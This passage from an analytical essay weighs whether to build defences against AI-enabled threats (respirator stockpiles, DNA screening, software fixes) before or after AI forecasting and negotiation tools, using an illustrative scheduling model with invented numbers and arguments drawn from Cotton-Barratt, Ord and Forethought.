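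| Searching for treaty terms that suit both sides | Coordination | Greatly, if AI becomes good at negotiation | Develop tests of what makes a good deal |
| Finding software flaws | Cyber | Greatly, and it already does | Leave most of it to companies |
| Designing vaccines and drugs | Biological | Probably greatly | Prepare trials and factories for the designs |
| Testing forecasts on new questions | Epistemic | Partly, because the events still have to happen | Start keeping records |
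| Building a treaty-verification system | Coordination | Partly, because both governments have to trust it | Test prototypes with both sides |
| Confirming and fixing flaws in open-source software | Cyber | Partly, because maintainers have to accept the fixes | Fund engineers to work with maintainers |
| Screening DNA orders | Biological | Partly, because every supplier has to take part | Work on rules and participation |
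| Getting officials used to working with forecasts | Epistemic | Only a little | Start with current tools |
| Recording how experts make decisions | Epistemic | Only a little | Start collecting |
| Building public support for a slowdown | Coordination | Only a little | Start the discussion |
| Installing fixes in hospitals and utilities | Cyber | Only a little | Hire staff and plan how to keep services running |
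| Testing whether air-cleaning chemicals are safe over several months | Biological | Hardly at all | Begin the studies |
| Making and storing respirators | Biological | Only a little, unless robots can do much of the manufacturing | Order them |

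## Under which assumptions does each order come out ahead?

AI can't do much to speed up respirator production. Whether to order respirators before building a forecasting system also depends on when the danger arrives, when the important decisions are made, and how much each project would delay the other. A small model can make these conditions exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and isn't taken from any of the sources discussed so far.

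### One team, one threat and one decision

Suppose a team can work on only one project at a time. It needs 18 months to get a defence into effective use, and 12 months to do the same for decision tools, which could be for forecasting, analysis or negotiation. A threat arrives in month *T*, and the defence helps only if it is in use by then. A crucial decision falls in month *K*, and the tools help only if the decision-makers already use them.

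If the team builds the defence first, it finishes the defence in month 18 and the tools in month 30. If it builds the tools first, it finishes them in month 12 and then starts on the defence. The tools might speed up that work, for example by showing the team which weaknesses matter most. Call the speed-up *s*, so that *s* = 0.5 means the team gets 50% more done each month. The defence is then ready in month

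12 + 18/(1 + *s*).

Only the defence-first order meets the threat if

18 ≤ *T* < 12 + 18/(1 + *s*).

With no speed-up, this window runs from month 18 to month 30. With *s* = 0.5, the defence takes 12 months instead of 18, and the window runs from month 18 to month 24. Only the tools-first order serves the decision if

12 ≤ *K* < 30.

The two orders conflict only when both conditions hold. The table shows the cases with no speed-up.

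| | Decision between months 12 and 30 | Decision earlier or later |
|---|---|---|
| Threat between months 18 and 30 | The orders conflict | Build the defence first |
| Threat earlier or later | Build the tools first | Either order does equally well |

How soon a threat arrives therefore doesn't determine which project should come first. If the threat arrives in month 10 and the decision falls in month 20, the team should build the tools first, because the defence would be too late even if the team started with it. An 18-month security project that a company started when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would also finish too late if open-weight models caught up within seven months. A threat in month 40 doesn't require the team to start with the defence either, since it could finish both projects by month 30.

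### How much would the tools have to help?

With these numbers, building the tools first delays the defence unless *s* is at least 2, which means that the tools would have to triple the team's speed. More generally, if the tools take *a* months and the defence takes *d* months, the tools make up for the time spent on them only if

*s* ≥ *a*/(*d* − *a*).

A crude tool that takes three months to build would need to speed up an 18-month defence by only 20% to break even. A 12-month tool would need to speed up a 30-month biological programme by about 67%. A 12-month tool could not save time on a defence that takes less than 12 months, because the team could finish the defence before the tool. This favours building quick prototypes before starting long projects, and it counts against delaying the fix for a known software flaw until a forecasting system is ready.

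However, long projects often consist mostly of work that better analysis can't speed up. If planning takes six of the defence's 18 months and manufacturing takes the other 12, even instant planning would give *s* = 0.5. For a respirator stockpile, *s* is probably much lower.

Cybersecurity looks more promising. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that defenders use AI to prioritise vulnerabilities as well as to find and fix them. A maintainer with hundreds of unread reports could save a lot of time if a tool reliably picked out the few flaws that attackers would exploit. But that tool would be closer to a security product than to a general forecasting system, so people who want to build defences first could also count it as a defence.

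There seems to be no published measurement of *s*. Researchers could estimate it for cybersecurity by giving two similar teams the same backlog of flaws, giving only one team the ranking tool, and comparing how long each team took to fix the flaws that attackers later tried to use.

### When the team can't meet both deadlines

Suppose both the threat and the decision fall in month 20. The threat brings a 4% risk of catastrophe, which the defence would halve, a reduction of two percentage points. The decision affects a later risk of 10%, which the tools would have to cut by a fifth to achieve the same reduction. The team should build the tools first if they would cut the later risk by more than a fifth, and the defence first if they would cut it by less.

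Which order comes out ahead can depend on how often leaders follow the tools' advice. Suppose the tools cut the later risk by 30% when leaders follow their advice and have no effect when they don't. Leaders would then have to follow the advice two-thirds of the time for the tools to match the defence. If they followed it a quarter of the time, the tools would reduce the risk by only 0.75 points. Most of the evidence that people act on AI forecasts comes from finance, so a two-thirds rate among public officials is a demanding assumption.

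Nobody knows *T* or *K*, so the team also has to consider how likely each is to fall in the period when the order matters. Suppose the threat and the decision could each come at any time in the next five years, with all times equally likely. With no speed-up, the threat has a 20% chance of arriving in the 12 months when only the defence-first order would have the defence ready, which gives that order an expected advantage of 20% of two points, or 0.4. The decision has a 30% chance of falling in the 18 months when only the tools-first order would have the tools ready. If the tools save one point, the expected advantage of building them first is 0.3, so the defence should still come first.

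With *s* = 0.5, the threat's window shrinks to six months and the defence-first advantage falls to 0.2, so the forecasting and coordination tools should come first. A speed-up can therefore change which order is better even when it is far too small to prevent a delay.

### Building the tools and getting people to use them

The 12 months for the tools include both building and adoption. Suppose building takes four months, and officials then need eight to test the tools and learn to use them. If AI can do the building in one month from month 18 onward, a team that built the defence first would deliver the tools in month 27 instead of month 30. The saving is only three months because automation doesn't shorten adoption.

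Officials who had already practised with a similar system would save more time. If they needed only two months to adopt the tools, the tools would be in use in month 21, and the tools-first order would have an advantage only for decisions made between months 12 and 21.

The split also lets the team overlap the two projects. It could build the tools in four months, hand them to the officials, and start on the defence while the officials spend eight months adopting the tools. The tools would be in use in month 12, as in the tools-first order, but the defence would be ready in month 22 even without a speed-up, eight months sooner than under that order. If helping the officials took half the team's time, the defence would be ready in month 26. Much of the conflict between the two orders therefore comes from assuming that the team must finish one project before starting the other.

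### What the model leaves out

In the model, an unfinished defence is worthless, but in practice half a stockpile of respirators could protect half the workers, and a software company can fix its most dangerous flaws long before the rest. If a threat is due before month 18, this partial protection strengthens the case for starting with defences. Crude forecasting and coordination tools can also be useful early, though a government would probably hesitate to base a major decision on one.

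A late defence can still help. Suppose the threat arrives in month 12 and the 4% risk is spread evenly over the next three years. A defence that halves the remaining risk saves about 1.67 points if it is ready in month 18 and one point if it is ready in month 30. In the model, this threat counts as lost under either order, but the earlier defence saves an extra 0.67 points. That is a reason to start with the defence even when it can't be ready before the threat arrives. The gain is much smaller than the two points at stake when a late defence is worthless, though, so tools that saved one point in month 20 would still come first.

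Threats and decisions also recur, so whichever project comes second still helps with later ones. Defence-first delays the tools from month 12 to month 30. Decisions made after month 30 benefit from the tools under either order, so the delay affects only the decisions made in those 18 months. A tools-first order with no speed-up leaves people without the defence for 12 extra months. The exception is an early decision that limits later ones, such as a treaty that governments can't easily renegotiate. Finnveden's arguments about path dependence therefore matter more to the tools-first case than the number of decisions the tools could improve.

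What people build may change when the threat arrives. Forethought thinks negotiation tools would probably have little effect on the overall speed of AI progress, but automating research in one field could help automate it in others. If a research tool brought the threat forward from month 26 to month 20, it could cancel the benefit of finishing the defence in month 24. Forethought recommends counting any such acceleration as a downside of the tool.

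Separate teams could also work in parallel, which would put the tools in use in month 12 and the defence in month 18. The order would then matter only if the teams competed for the same money or officials.

It is less clear how often the two kinds of tools compete for money. Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the main constraint on using AI for cyber defence is how funders allocate money, more than a shortage of it. It estimates that for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI capabilities, about $1 goes to philanthropic research on AI safety and security, and almost none of that dollar reaches cybersecurity. If a funder could attract even a small part of the $400, both kinds of tools could receive more money, but a foundation with a fixed budget would still have to choose between them this year.

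### An older argument for preparing for early risks

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early. He was responding to Ord's case for leaving much of the work on specific risks until later. Only people already working can help with a risk that comes soon, while many others will have time to work on one that comes late. Extra work usually achieves less when others have already done a lot, so an hour spent on the early risk may achieve more even if that risk is less likely.

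He compared safety research for AI that arrives within 20 years (S) with research for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L). In his first model, the value of a little extra work on S relative to L is

*p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total amount of work people will do on the problem before they need a solution. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, although the scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

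Only five to eight people estimated each ratio, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest estimate of each ratio gives about 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion.

His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total done so far is still a 1% increase years later. The value of work on a scenario then depends on how likely the scenario is and how much work people have already done on it. With the median estimates, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thought the truth lay between the two models and tentatively recommended more attention to early AI.

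This argument favours building defences first only if they address the earlier risk, and a decision about AI could come before a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt's models also have no minimum lead time, so every extra hour slightly raises the chance of solving the problem, however close the deadline is. That suits research, where one good idea may be enough, but a factory that needs 18 months can't deliver respirators in ten months. For physical defences, the model with fixed dates is probably more realistic.

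Automation would strengthen his argument. If AI supplies a huge amount of labour before the later risk arrives, *r*(L) becomes much larger and an hour of human work on that risk today is worth less. But this assumes that the AI labour will be available and suited to the problem, and Cotra doubts both.

Cotton-Barratt also considered why people might neglect early risks. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an early risk with a 1% chance of occurring will usually look foolish afterwards. An official who buys respirators that nobody ends up needing has the same problem, even if the purchase was sensible.

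Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early scenarios deserve priority. It compares worlds in which AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that, to reduce the risk of AI takeover, experienced people who can start immediately should focus on the earlier scenarios, because few others will have time to help. It recommends that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to use large sums well and money might later buy AI labour.

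Forethought's note reaches a different answer for work that would improve the future if humanity avoids a takeover, and it counts improving society's epistemics as such work. Forethought tentatively thinks this work matters most if full automation is more than ten years away. That weakens the case for rushing general epistemic tools, though a tool that helped a government avoid a takeover in 2028 would count as work for scenarios where automation comes sooner. Forethought describes the note as rough and says that estimates made on a different day could easily have changed which scenario looked best.

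### The assumptions that decide the order

The table lists the assumptions each side relies on and the evidence that should change people's minds. Both sides can be right about different projects, since a respirator stockpile and a software scanner have very different lead times.

| Assumption | To build defences first | To build tools first | Observation that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | The threat arrives after a defence started now would be ready, but before one started later would be | The threat arrives too soon for either order, or late enough for both projects | An open-weight model matches a restricted one, or a laboratory trial finds that AI greatly helps skilled scientists |
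| Lead time | The defence takes long enough that a delay matters, and it can't be hurried | The tools are quick to build, or officials need a long time to get used to them | Records of how long similar stockpiles, software updates and government systems took |
| Uptake | Officials would rarely act on the tools' advice | Officials would act on it often enough to change important decisions | A trial in which officials write down their plans before and after they see a forecast |
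| Speed-up of defence work | Better analysis would save little time | Better analysis would save much of the time spent building the tools | Two teams do the same defensive work, one with the tools and one without |
| Automation | AI will soon make the tools cheap to build but won't make the defence much faster | AI will soon speed up the defence, while adopting the tools will still take people a long time | Regular tests of how much of each project AI can do |
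| Interchangeable resources | The same people, money or officials could do either job, and they would reduce risk more by working on defences | The same people, money or officials could do either job, and they would reduce risk more by working on tools | Whether staff move between the fields, and whether funders cut one kind of grant to pay for the other |

Funders could collect some of this evidence cheaply. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that foundations should keep testing how much of their grantees' work AI can do, and track how much of their spending goes to AI labour. A funder could learn from such tests, for example, that AI can build forecasting software but can't yet run a respirator programme.

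Uptake and lead times are more useful to study than arrival times, because researchers can measure them before a disaster. By the time an AI-enabled pandemic showed which estimate of arrival times was right, it would be too late for a government to start its defence 18 months earlier.

### The case for a mixed portfolio

Most writers on this subject prefer a mixture, which has its own assumptions and doesn't have to be a compromise between the other two positions.

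One reason is uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. In the essay on broad timelines, Ord gives a median date of 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to 100 years away. He compares a minister who picks whichever date is convenient to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt next year. A group that prepared only for the most likely date would make a similar mistake. It would have nothing ready if transformative AI came sooner, and would have missed slower, more valuable projects if it came later.

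Those slower projects can be worth doing despite a fairly high risk of finishing too late. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the same reasoning, training a new generation of biosecurity engineers could be worthwhile if the benefits were large enough.

Diminishing returns are another reason to mix. For problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. Society should then divide its spending in proportion to how much each kind of work matters. If doubling spending on defences would remove twice as much risk as doubling spending on tools, defences should get two thirds of the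 total.

But the best mix for society may not be the best mix for each funder. Suppose companies have already spent $90 million on defences and nobody has funded the tools. A charity with $10 million should give all of it to the tools, because defences already have more than their two-thirds share. If the $90 million had gone to the tools instead, the charity should give everything to defences. The logarithmic assumption also fails for some work. The second ten million respirators may protect about as many essential workers as the first, so a government has less reason to stop halfway through a stockpile.

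Otto and SammyDMartin give a reason to mix the two kinds of tools, because an attacker can choose where to strike. They argue that if hostile AI wins in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, it can break the whole defensive system. A country with excellent cybersecurity but no biological defences would still be vulnerable. They recommend several imperfect layers of defence, so that one may catch what another misses. This works best when the layers fail for different reasons. If security teams, hospitals and ministers all relied on the same faulty AI adviser, a single mistake could weaken every layer at once.

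Work on defences can also improve the analysis. Ord generally favoured leaving specific research until later, but allowed that some might be needed early to find out whether a risk is credible. A team that tries to distribute respirators in one city will learn how long delivery takes and whether people wear them. Forecasters could use those results, which they could not have got from analysis alone.

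If the team in the model split its time equally between the two projects from the start, it would finish the tools in month 24 and the defence in month 30. Building the tools first would deliver the defence just as soon and the tools a year earlier. Mixing the two works better when different people specialise, or when one project can continue while the other waits for officials or factories. Ord also prefers specialisation. In a later interview summarised by Wiblin, he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that would produce results within a year or two, and wanted different people to prepare for different dates.

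People who favour a portfolio still disagree about its proportions. A commenter replying to Ord expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, but expected work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI arrives early. If so, the portfolio should lean towards early dangers. Ord agrees that governments do too little to prepare for early AI, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk may focus on it too much.

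The commenter's claim is most convincing for work that lasts, such as stockpiling respirators and training officials to use forecasts. People who want to hedge against both early and late dangers could therefore start with that work, whichever order they prefer for the rest.
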